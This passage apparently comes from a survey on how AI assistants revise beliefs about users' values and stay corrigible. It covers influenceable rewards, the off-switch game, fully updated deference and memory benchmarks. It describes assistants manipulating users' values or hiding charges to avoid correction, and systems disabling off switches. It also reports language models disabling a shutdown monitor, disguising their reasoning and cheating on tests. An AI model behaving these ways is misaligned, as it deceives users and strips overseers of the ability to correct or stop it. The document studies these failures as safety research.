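So far Alice's values have changed for reasons of her own. But an assistant that talks to her every day can also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent's actions affect the state of the world and earn rewards from a fixed reward function. In the dynamic version, the person's state of mind $\theta$, which determines their reward function, can change as well:

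$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world and $a$ the AI's action. The same event can now have several values, depending on which $\theta$ is used to evaluate it. In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he rates at −100 now but would rate at +100 once he believed them. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, the running total for converting him is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and positive from the third onward. By his original values, the system should never have started showing him the theories.

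Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count.

| Objective | How it scores the AI's behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By what the person wants at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | By what they want at the end | Objections they had before the influence count for nothing |
| Initial reward | By what they wanted at the start | It can lock in early wants that they would have outgrown |
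| Natural shifts | By what they would have wanted without the AI | It gives up on helping them improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time | By present wants, with no influence allowed | It may leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic | By immediate reward only | Some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged | By one reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Acceptable only if every possible self rates it at least as high as inaction | Inaction may be the only option |

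Even initial reward, which ignores what a person later wants, can lead a system to change that person. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there against his later wishes.

Some existing methods resemble these objectives. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time approximate real-time reward. Training a language model on people's ratings approximates final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so the model can score higher by flattering or misleading them. Both methods can therefore reward an AI for influencing people in ways they wouldn't have chosen. Carroll and colleagues demonstrate this incentive with toy examples and a theorem. Their comparisons with real systems rest on simplifications, so the result doesn't measure how much such systems influence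 people. Shorter planning horizons don't reliably prevent the problem either, since clickbait attracts clicks immediately and the resulting loss of trust shows up only over a longer horizon.

An assistant trained to keep Alice satisfied might find that she is easier to please with cheap flights once she stops worrying about the climate. If it talked her out of the worry, a drift model would record the change accurately, and the assistant's picture of her would be correct at every stage. Alice would still have reason to object to the assistant's influence on her values.

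Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would too often recommend doing nothing, and that some influence is unavoidable. They propose to govern it. A system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that keep the course of that person's values within certain limits. Under one limit, the system may not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. They measure the conflict $D$ at each moment, discount later moments by $\gamma$, and cap the total:

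$$\sum_t \gamma^t D(\theta_t, s_t) \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $s_t$ includes both the person's circumstances and their beliefs about those circumstances. A second constraint limits how much the person would, at the end, regret the course of events. The model also represents the AI's actions separately from the design of the interaction, such as how a screen frames a choice. This separation would help establish whether the algorithm or its designers caused a change.

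The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and an assistant could meet both of these limits by the wrong means. Talking Alice out of her concern for the climate would reduce the conflict between her values and her taste for cheap flights. She might later be glad of the change, as Bob would be glad of his conspiracy theories. Protection against this would have to come from the limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs that Kanwal and Tran also want, which are the hardest to define.

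### Learning that the learner cannot steer

An assistant can also leave Alice's values alone and interfere with what it learns about them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that gives equal probability to two reward functions, one that values cakes and one that values deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which function is right, though it already knows the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, the two functions stay equally probable, and causing three deaths has an expected score of $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, so it causes the deaths without asking.

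The agent's mistake is to foresee what it would learn without already believing it. Armstrong's condition excludes this. For every reward function $R$, action $a$ and fact $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(R \mid h, a)\right] = P(R \mid h)$$

The agent may expect to learn something, but no action may change the average of the probabilities it expects to end up with. This must hold given any fact $h$. Otherwise, an agent could keep the overall average fixed and still gain by avoiding a remark such as "the right option is whichever is harder".

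Now suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 to Alice wanting offsets. It can ask a neutral question, to which 90% of people who want offsets say yes and 90% of people who don't want them say no. The probability then becomes 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance, so the average is still 0.5. Or it can ask, "Wouldn't you like to do your bit for the planet?", to which 95% of people say yes whether or not they want offsets. If it treats answers to this question as if they were answers to the neutral one, the average rises to 0.86. An assistant that earns commission on offsets would therefore have an incentive to ask the second question.

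A consistent Bayesian assistant would gain nothing from the trick. If it knows how leading the question is, it learns nothing from the answer. If it doesn't know, it expects the same average from both questions. The danger arises when an assistant is given a fixed rule for learning from answers, such as "count every yes as odds of 9 to 1", and a separate, better model for predicting what Alice will say.

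*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) adds that keeping the average constant isn't enough. An assistant could ask something so confusing that Alice answers at random, then treat her answer as final. The average stays at 0.5, but the answer no longer reflects her view. The paper's stronger requirement is that the reward function depend only on facts outside the agent's control. Its "counterfactual" method meets this requirement by having the agent learn what the person would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy.

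The requirement is hard to apply to values that the assistant can change. The assistant partly controls what Alice wants today, so the target has to be what she wanted before they met, or what she would want without it. These two targets correspond to Carroll and colleagues' initial reward and natural shifts, and they have the same faults. Unsteerable learning removes one motive for manipulating Alice, but it leaves any motive that comes from the values themselves, as Derek's case shows.

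Neither revision nor update detects manipulated input. Both have a success postulate, which requires the assistant to accept "Alice wants offsets" however it obtained her answer. Friedman and Halpern show that both operations assume an input carries no information beyond its own truth, so they ignore that she was answering a leading question. Versions of revision that reject implausible inputs don't solve this, because her answer may be plausible. To notice the problem, the assistant must record its own part in the exchange ("she said yes after I asked it that way"). It can then treat that record as an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that her answer shows what she wants, or include it in the likelihood. If the assistant has persuaded her, her report is true and there is nothing to undercut, so the record can show only who caused the change.

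### When the employer replaces the objective

When Alice's employer says "Book the cheapest fare", the assistant should neither revise nor update its beliefs about Alice, because the instruction is not evidence about her values. Revising them would mean concluding that it had misread her, and updating them would mean concluding that she had changed. The assistant should instead update the statement "my instruction is to follow Alice's preferences". In a probabilistic system, it would keep the same posterior over her reward function but stop using it to choose fares.

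Some instructions contain evidence. "Book the cheapest fare, she told us she doesn't mind" is an instruction together with a report about Alice. The assistant should process the two separately, so that the report still counts as evidence if the employer later withdraws the instruction.

Armstrong gives a rule for replacing an objective without treating the replacement as evidence. When a signal tells the agent to switch from reward function $u$ to $v$, it begins to maximise

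$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u \to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u \to u)$$

where $u \to v$ means that the signal gets through and $u \to u$ that a very unlikely fault blocks it. If the assistant expects 10 points from following Alice's preferences and 4 from finding cheap fares, it deducts 4 and adds 10, so it expects 10 whether or not the employer makes the switch. It pursues her preferences before the signal and cheap fares afterwards, and gains nothing by hastening or preventing the change. One drawback is that it doesn't prepare for the new objective at all. Even if it knew that the cheap-fare rule would start on Monday, it could buy Alice a year of non-refundable rail tickets on Sunday.

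While the employer's rule is in force, Alice may travel by coach for three months because coaches are cheapest. Those trips are no evidence that she likes coaches. The rule undercuts that inference, just as the ear infection undercut the inference from her train trips. Her values may also change during that time. An assistant that was 96% sure she cared about emissions when the rule began, and has heard nothing since, should be about 74% sure when the employer drops the rule three months later. It would do well to ask her before it buys offsets again.

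## Corrigibility under each method

An assistant can fail to be corrigible by ignoring a correction or by preventing people from making one. Soares and colleagues set conditions for corrigibility that cover both failures. As *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates them, a corrigible system shuts down when people ask it to, doesn't keep them from asking, doesn't cause its own shutdown, builds only systems that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. Bayesian researchers have a well-known argument that a system unsure of people's values has its own reasons to accept shutdown. AGM theorists have written little about shutdown or oversight, but one could also build an argument from their Success postulate.

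### Why an uncertain assistant would ask

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* lists three premises of the Bayesian argument: the system's only objective is to satisfy people's preferences, it is uncertain at first what those are, and people's behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives such a system a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan without approval, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can propose the plan and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the system off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a utility of zero.

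*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant may book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. The assistant thinks the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 points to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 points on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel and approves, in which case it is worth 30 points on average, so asking is worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$ points.

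Write $U$ for what the plan is worth to her. The gain from asking is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

When the plan looks good on average, the gain equals the probability that the plan would harm Alice times the average harm when it does. Here that is $0.4 \times 20 = 8$ points, all from bookings that Alice would stop. The gain shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident.

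| Possible value of the hotel | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Any |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from asking is never negative if the person chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the system thinks both benefit and harm are possible. If the system thinks harm is impossible, the gain is zero, and any inconvenience in asking is enough to make it act alone. A small gain can also be outweighed. Suppose waiting for Alice's answer risks losing the room, and that risk lowers the expected value of asking by 1 point. The assistant still asks when the hotel could be worth −40 to 60, but not when it could be worth −10 to 90, because the gain is then only half a point.

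The system also has to treat the person's answer as evidence. If the assistant expected Alice to approve 60% of proposals at random, asking about the first hotel would be worth only $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ points, and it would do better to book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random off switch to lightning, which gives a robot no evidence about whether its plan was good. They also accept that some people should not have the switch, such as a toddler whom a self-driving car is taking to preschool, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

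### Misheard answers

Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$. She might say no when she wants the hotel, or yes when she doesn't. If the hotel could be worth −10 to 90, asking is now worth

$$0.9 \times 45\,(1-\varepsilon) - 0.1 \times 5\,\varepsilon = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

This falls below 40, the value of booking at once, when $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. The errors might come from a bad phone line, which builders can repair. But they might also come from Alice being polite, bargaining, or fooling herself about what she wants, and builders can't make people's reports about themselves perfectly accurate.

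Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning what she thinks. At an error rate of 2%, an assistant that must obey her answer expects slightly less than 40 points. An assistant that can act as it likes after hearing her answer expects exactly 40, because it books either way. After she says no, it updates as a good Bayesian should, to a probability of about 84% that she doesn't want the hotel. It still overrules her and books, since the hotel would be worth 45 points on average if she did want it and she would lose only 5 if she didn't.

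How much error the assistant can tolerate depends on the kind of error. In Neth's model, Alice is equally likely to make a mistake whether the hotel would delight her or hardly matter to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann rule, which assumes people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Alice could then give the wrong answer about 8% of the time before the assistant did better by not asking, a higher rate than in Neth's model. But for any error rate above zero, Neth can still describe an assistant confident enough in its plan to skip the question.

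A further objection is that AI systems might not value learning. The off-switch result resembles a theorem by I. J. Good, which shows that free information never leaves an agent worse off on average. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will conditionalise. Exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable, so a realistic assistant should have some doubt that it will update correctly, and refusing free information can then be rational. Builders might also want an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst case. Such an assistant sometimes avoids evidence because it could be misled.

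The person may also lack information that the system has. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned system to resist shutdown. According to *Core Safety Values*, the same work shows that giving the person more information, or the system less, can weaken the system's incentive to wait.

### Errors in the system's own model

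The examples so far assume that the system has an accurate model of its own situation. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's game, a person wants one of two things, with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 points to someone who wants the first and −50 to someone who wants the second, while a safe action is worth 1 point to both. One system in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into 54.

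In 5% of cases, the system has the error and the person wants the second thing. The system then takes the risky action regardless of what anyone tells it, because it calculates a large gain. These cases lower the average score by 2.5 points, and no case earns more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders people give. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because a faulty system has no more reason to obey an order to shut down than an order to take the safe action.

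If the builders hard-code shutdown, people can order the safe action and then shutdown. Working systems earn 1 point and faulty ones stop at 0, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a way around the switch, a faulty system will use it. Carey tries two fixes. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes every system shut down, including the ones that work. The second compensates the system for what it would otherwise have earned, a cruder rule similar to Armstrong's for replacing an objective. This leaves the system almost indifferent to shutting down, so it avoids the switch for even the slightest benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

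Testing the model against people's choices can fail too. One proposal has a system follow orders for a trial period, check whether its model predicted them, and defer permanently if it didn't. Alice's assistant could pass this test and still be wrong. If she always orders a refundable ticket for the 9:05 train, but the assistant's model includes only the train, it predicts every order and then buys her a non-refundable ticket when the trial ends.

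Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that people can check thoroughly, rather than on the whole prior and reward model being right. The rest of the system would need a slight incentive to keep that module. Neth has a similar objection to relying on priors. The off-switch game was meant to spare builders from specifying the right reward function, but if people's answers can mislead the system, whether it defers depends on its prior over reward functions, which is presumably just as hard to specify.

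### When there is nothing left to learn

A system that keeps learning also uses up its reason to defer. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference, and the argument has five steps:

1. An uncertain system accepts shutdown because a person's objection tells it something about the right reward function.
2. An objection can do this only if people's behaviour is evidence about that function, so the system can also learn by watching what people do.
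3. Once the system has all the evidence it can get, a further objection tells it nothing. No observation can settle whatever uncertainty remains, so the system acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, just as if it had one fixed reward function.
4. It then has no more reason to accept shutdown than a system that was certain from the start.
5. A system that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can finish learning and act on the result.

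The fifth step is the most worrying because it applies while the system is still uncertain. Suppose there are three equally likely reward functions, and the system's best plan for each scores 10 under that function and 0 under the other two. If people switch the system off and do the job themselves, they score 6. Acting on a guess scores only 3.3 on average, so shutting down is better than guessing. But if the system can stay on, watch people until it knows which function is right, and then act, it scores 10. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noticed that a system with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its switch and learn before deciding.

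Builders can't avoid this problem by making the right reward function impossible to learn from behaviour. People's objections are behaviour too, so they would no longer be evidence about that function, and the system would have no reason to defer to them even at the first step.

Defenders of the Bayesian approach reply that if the builders gave the true reward function some probability at the start, and the system updated correctly, its final beliefs will be right. Any shutdown it resists would then be a mistake by people's own standards. On this view, the real problems are a wrong prior and the competitive disadvantage of building systems that keep their beliefs accurate instead of merely acting effectively.

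Critics largely accept this diagnosis but don't find it reassuring. Many researchers wanted corrigibility as protection in case the prior or the assumed link between values and behaviour is wrong. Deference that lasts only if both are correct can't provide that protection. Uncertainty may still be useful as a stopgap while systems have a lot to learn and researchers improve their models of human choice.

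The critics have the stronger argument, because small errors in the assumed link between values and behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward function. After ten train trips, the assistant whose model left out Alice's ear condition puts the odds that she wants to cut her emissions at 59,049 to 1. It is wrong but almost certain, so it values asking her before buying an offset at only about 0.00003 points and has almost no reason to check.

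### The argument from Success

An AGM assistant should avoid this difficulty and always be open to correction if three premises hold: people correct it by telling it things, the success postulate requires it to accept what they tell it, and it acts on what it accepts. Each premise needs testing, and no AGM theorist is known to have made this argument.

AGM theory has one advantage, which is that the assistant never reaches a state where new input stops affecting its beliefs. However many bookings support the belief that Alice cares about emissions, she can remove it by saying once that she doesn't. Entrenchment determines which other beliefs the assistant gives up, but not whether it accepts the input. A Bayesian assistant, by contrast, can become so confident that her denial barely changes its belief, and if its prior is zero or one, her denial has no effect.

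An assistant often loses little by always obeying. If it mishears Alice 2% of the time and always does what it heard, it scores 39.7 points on the hotel that could be worth −10 to 90, against 40 for an assistant that never asks. Giving her a veto therefore lowers the score by about a third of a point per booking. At an error rate of 10%, the loss is 3.6 points, which is more serious but may still be acceptable if the assistant's own estimate of the hotel could be badly wrong.

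The first premise is only partly true. People also correct machines by pressing buttons, pulling plugs and pushing robot arms, and something has to turn these acts into statements. Even "Stop" is a command rather than a statement. The assistant might record it as "Alice wants me to stop" or as "I am to stop". If its employer's instructions take priority over Alice's wishes, only the second settles what it should do. The success postulate guarantees that the assistant will accept whichever statement it records, even a wrong one.

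Success also applies equally to all speakers, so the system accepts whatever the last speaker said. Protected beliefs or a list of credible inputs would limit this, but they could also block a genuine correction. Hudson defines corrigibility more narrowly, as openness to changes made through designated channels, and warns that corrigibility could let someone redirect a system from a broadly beneficial goal to one that serves private interests. Success needs a similar restriction from outside AGM theory.

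The weakest premise is that accepting corrections is enough. AGM theory covers how an agent changes its beliefs, but not how it chooses its actions. Suppose the assistant accepts "Alice wants offsets" and estimates that each one is worth 2 points to her after subtracting its price. She has ten trips coming up, so it expects buying offsets to gain her 20 points. It has also noticed she objects to most extra charges when she sees them on a bill. If it lists the offsets, it expects her to say she doesn't want them, and it knows it would believe her and stop buying them. Based on its current beliefs about her, stopping would be a mistake that loses her 20 points.

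The assistant could instead hide the charge by including it in the fare. This makes her expenses harder to claim, a loss of 1 point, so the assistant expects a net gain of 19 points. It would still obey a correction, but it has made sure she won't give one. Its beliefs can satisfy all eight AGM postulates throughout. The incentive to protect a mistaken belief comes from planning with that belief and foreseeing its loss, not from the belief itself.

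Accepted statements can be worse than probabilities at giving an assistant a reason to ask for correction. An assistant that accepts that Alice wants offsets sees no possible harmful outcome, as with the hotel worth 0 to 100, and gains nothing by asking her. A Bayesian assistant that puts the probability at 0.69 would gain about 0.6 points per trip by asking, provided she answered reliably. AGM revision ensures that an assistant obeys the corrections it receives, while Bayesian uncertainty gives it some reason to seek them.

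Accepting a correction may also leave related errors uncorrected. When Alice says "I don't want offsets", an assistant making a minimal change can give up only its belief that wanting to cut emissions means wanting offsets. It still believes that she wants to cut her emissions, and next week it pays extra for an electric taxi. She has to correct each consequence as she notices it. A Bayesian assistant would at least lower the probability that she wants to cut her emissions, though perhaps not by much. If people who care about emissions are half as likely to refuse offsets as people who don't, her refusal lowers that probability from 0.96 to 0.93. Both assistants would do better to ask her why she doesn't want offsets.

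### Putting corrigibility outside the picture of Alice

Neither method of changing beliefs is enough to make an assistant corrigible. Two designs published in 2025 are meant to secure corrigibility separately, so that it doesn't depend on how well the assistant understands people's values.

*Core Safety Values* replaces the usual single reward with five ranked values. In order of priority, the system should wait for approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid actions that are hard to reverse, and do its task well. It maximises a weighted sum of these values, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a safety violation. If a hotel can be worth between −90 and 90 points, the penalty for booking without approval must exceed 180 points, the largest difference the hotel could make. At an error rate of 2%, where Neth's assistant stopped deferring,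 this assistant still asks. It doesn't need to be uncertain about Alice's preferences or to get reliable answers from her.

For a single decision, the paper proves that the best policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and sends only true messages. If the system has learned the five values imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the error. The corresponding theorem for repeated decisions covers much less than it seems to. It requires the safety margins to outweigh anything the system might gain in later rounds, but the weights limit how large those margins can be. Its conditions can all hold only if the system values a reward one round ahead less than a tenth as much as an immediate one, which excludes an assistant that plans a holiday a week in advance.

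The paper itself sets out other limits. Corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results, because a system that always waits for approval can do harm if its overseer approves bad plans. The paper therefore assumes an overseer who switches the system off whenever the plan looks worse than doing nothing. It also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system altered by hackers will ever become incorrigible, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Builders also need a way to measure the five values. Current tests of truthfulness and of irreversible side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words), but not yet for agents that work for hours. A truthful assistant could still use leading questions to influence what Alice approves.

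Hudson's Corrigibility Transformation keeps the system's original goal but changes how it earns reward. The first step sounds perverse: the system gets the power to refuse any correction at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing corrections in other ways. The second step pays it, at the moment it chooses an action, whatever that action would have earned in the long run if it had refused all corrections. The last step adds a small bonus, $\delta$, for accepting them:

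$$R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{accept}]$$

Here $Q$ is the expected long-run reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, as measured by the original goal. The system considers only this immediate reward, so it has no future reward to protect. Alice's bill is an example.

| What the assistant does | Value under its original goal | Reward after the transformation |
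|---|---|---|
| Lists the charge and refuses her correction | 20 | 20 |
| Lists the charge and accepts it | 0 | 20 + δ |
| Hides the charge and would refuse a correction | 19 | 19 |
| Hides the charge and would accept one | 19 | 19 + δ |

Under the original goal, an assistant that can't refuse corrections hides the charge. After the transformation, its best option is to list the charge and accept what Alice says. This result requires some penalty for hiding the charge. Without one, the assistant would be indifferent between the honest bill and the misleading one. Hudson advises builders to attach at least a small penalty to interfering with corrections.

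Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and loses no performance before a correction arrives. The proof covers any original goal that doesn't include its own survival. An extension covers new systems that the AI creates, but it assumes someone can list the actions that would create an incorrigible system. Builders would also have to decide which of Alice's remarks count as corrections. The transformation protects only designated channels, so if those carried only the employer's instructions, the assistant could still hide the charge from Alice.

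Hudson also tested the idea in a simple grid world, where an agent heading for its target might meet shutdown requests sent either through a designated channel or outside it. The agent could press buttons to block either kind, and Hudson wanted it to accept the designated requests and block the others. Agents trained on the transformed goal usually did this, while agents trained in other ways, such as with rewards for accepting updates, almost never did. In another grid world, large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well overall as the transformed goal, but they led the agent to pass up ripe fruit and look for situations that would trigger an update.

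The 2026 version of the paper adds an experiment on three language models, which had to write code for tasks they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw that they meant to cheat. When the models also learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it in 1% of runs, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost none. This made the models easier to stop, but they still tried to cheat in 92% of runs. Hudson didn't train the models on a corrigible goal, so the experiment shows only that they follow a description of one.

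Training might produce corrigibility more directly. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that if training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, corrigibility could become a stable result that further training reinforces. That would be harder to achieve with a model that thinks about what training will do to it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a language model that occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will shape later models. This reasoning is about the model's own goals, which it seems to think its developers share, rather than its picture of a user. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them from correction.

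## Tests on language-model assistants

Many language-model assistants now keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next, so they face Alice's problem in practice. An assistant may search its notes and find an old message from Alice saying she takes trains for the climate. The message is genuine, but as *BeliefShift* (2026) points out, a past statement doesn't show whether the person still believes it, has replaced it or taken it back.

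Memory can also make an assistant more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. In the tests of *Beyond Similarity* (2026), assistants failed 19.3% of sycophancy checks without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. The cause is hard for users to spot. Twelve of the software developers in *MemoSync* (2026) could not see which memory their coding agent was following as it worked, and no participant maintained the agent's memory continuously. *Operative Contexts* calls the resulting failure silent contextual misalignment, in which outdated or misapplied information guides what an assistant does without the user knowing.

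Earlier research tried to change beliefs inside the model itself. In 2024 Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata, a database of facts. They then edited single facts in the model and compared its probabilities with those of an exact Bayesian agent. The edits carried over poorly to related facts. They also described a problem they call complete corrigibility. Builders want to be able to change any belief, even to something as implausible as the moon being made of cheese, but nobody can list everything else that should change as a result.

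Notes kept outside the model are easier to find and change. But *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) observes that an agent's beliefs may be spread over its memory, retrieved text, summaries and the model's parameters, whereas AGM theory assumes a single belief set. If Alice's assistant deletes the note "she cares about emissions", a summary of last month's conversations may still contain the same belief.

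### Recording a correction and acting on it

The experiments in *HabitusMem* separate what a memory contains from what an assistant does with it. One language model, the writer, reads the user's history and current request and lists the relevant beliefs, each with its evidence, scope and status. A belief's status is active, superseded (a later preference has replaced it) or retracted (the user has asked the assistant to stop using it). Another model, the agent, acts on that list. For each new request, the writer makes a new list from the raw history instead of revising an old one. This avoids the problems of repeated revision, but the results therefore don't show what happens to a stored belief over a long series of corrections.

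The system's developers used two benchmarks. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) contains conversations between chatbots and 1,000 user personas, whose preferences are mostly implicit and sometimes change. Its test set has 5,000 questions. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) has 56 users with hand-annotated preferences, and 771 subtasks such as ordering a delivery or booking travel. Each agent attempted every subtask four times.

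| What the agent received | PersonaMem-v2: correct answers (Qwen / DeepSeek agent) | VitaBench 2.0: success in all four attempts (Qwen / DeepSeek agent) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6% / 26.3% | 1.8% / 1.3% |
| Best rival memory system | 48.9% / 43.8% | 10.0% / 9.3% |
| HabitusMem's list of beliefs | 53.7% / 48.4% | 13.1% / 12.8% |
| The full history | 56.9% / 52.2% | 13.0% / 11.0% |
| The user's true preferences | Not tested | 11.9% / 15.7% |

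On PersonaMem-v2, the list beat the best rival by less than five points and scored lower than the full history, which was about 62 times as long. On VitaBench 2.0, even agents given the user's true preferences rarely succeeded in all four attempts at a task. Most failures there must therefore come from carrying out the task, so a better picture of the user would not prevent them.

The developers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 hardly changed when they left out the training examples about revising beliefs, rising by 0.7 points with the Qwen agent and falling by 1.1 with DeepSeek. A writer trained only to produce lists directly from a history did slightly better there than the full system, but worse on VitaBench 2.0. Removing the evidence, scope and status fields lowered accuracy by 1.3 and 1.9 points, and hiding the current request from the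 writer lowered it by about 14. Most of the gain on PersonaMem-v2 therefore came from choosing beliefs relevant to the question, and little from tracking how they had changed.

Small controlled tests examined the status field directly, with ten cases per condition. When a user had replaced one preference with another, both agents answered correctly in nine cases. When a user had asked the assistant to stop using a preference, the writer recorded the request in all ten cases, but the Qwen agent respected it in only one and the DeepSeek agent in two. Ten cases are few, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance. If Alice said "leave my emissions out of it", an assistant like this would record her request correctly but probably still recommend offsets.

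The argument that an AGM assistant would always be open to correction depends on the assistant acting on what it accepts. These agents had the right statement available and didn't act on it. One possible reason is that a retraction only rules something out, whereas a replacement preference gives the agent something else to recommend. Builders could delete retracted preferences before the agent sees them, but the agent sometimes needs them to know what to avoid. In one PersonaMem-v2 question, a user had asked the assistant to forget a taste for modernist architecture, and three of the four possible answers appealed to that taste in different words. The agent chose the fourth because its notes named the preference to avoid.

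*Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) also isolates this step. It keeps the task and the stored evidence fixed, changes only the information that determines which evidence currently applies, and measures how much worse the answers get.

### Following the consequences

After Alice mentions her ear infection, the assistant should also withdraw what it inferred from her bookings. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies such withdrawals. In its example, an assistant believes a user is free on Friday afternoon, so it plans a review for three o'clock. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. An assistant that corrects only its note about Friday still schedules the review.

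StateGraph looks for pairs of beliefs that may be connected and asks a language model whether the later belief would still hold if the earlier one failed. If it would not, the link is strict, and StateGraph withdraws both beliefs unless it finds independent support for the later one. If the earlier belief only contributes some support, StateGraph marks the later one as uncertain instead. Doyle's truth maintenance systems withdrew beliefs in much the same way in the 1970s, but they needed someone to supply the links, which StateGraph recovers from ordinary conversation.

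Wang and colleagues wrote 50 test cases and compared StateGraph with their own reconstruction of CUPMem, a rival that also searches for consequences. Their score penalises both missed consequences and beliefs withdrawn by mistake. StateGraph scored 6.9 points higher for beliefs one step away from the change and 26.0 points higher for beliefs three or more steps away. Alice's offsets are three steps from her bookings. StateGraph also used fewer tokens, about 12,500 per case against 90,600. The test set is small, though, and the same people wrote it and built StateGraph.

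### A memory graph and the AGM postulates

Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, claims formal guarantees for Kumiho, a memory system that Park's company sells. Kumiho never overwrites a record. When a user's preference changes, the system adds a new version and moves the "current" label to it from the old one. Park argues that this satisfies Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality, together with two postulates for belief bases, Relevance and Core-Retainment, which allow a contraction to remove a belief only if it helped to imply the belief being given up. Park leaves open whether Kumiho satisfies Superexpansion and Subexpansion, and rejects Recovery, arguing that withdrawn beliefs should come back only when someone deliberately restores an old version.

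The guarantees cover a very simple language. Each stored belief is a triple of an item, a property and a value, such as "colour preference, summary, warm tones". The logic treats different triples as independent, so none implies or contradicts another. This makes Consistency easy to satisfy, because "Alice prefers trains" and "Alice prefers planes" count as compatible.

It also creates a problem for Vacuity. In Park's main example, a user who liked warm tones says they now prefer cool ones, and Kumiho drops its belief that the user likes warm tones. That is sensible, but the two statements are compatible in the logic, so Vacuity would require Kumiho to keep both. The example therefore violates a postulate that Park lists as proved. A rule allowing each item only one current summary would fix this, but the logic doesn't contain one.

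Relevance and Core-Retainment have a gap that Park partly concedes. If two beliefs share a record, withdrawing one also removes the other, even if the second did not help imply the first. In the proofs, Park counts a shared record as a sufficient connection. Suppose Alice's assistant had saved "prefers trains, likes window seats" as one record. Withdrawing the belief about trains would also delete the one about window seats, which would fail the stability test. Storing one belief per record, which Kumiho allows, prevents this.

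A language model still has to turn each remark into a triple, select the record that the remark replaces, and determine whether any conclusions that depended on the old record should change. If it files "Alice prefers planes" under a new heading, the old record about trains stays current. Park reports that Kumiho passed all 49 scenarios in an automated test of the claimed postulates, but such tests can't show that the model will select the right record when a user speaks.

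### When Bayesian updating helps

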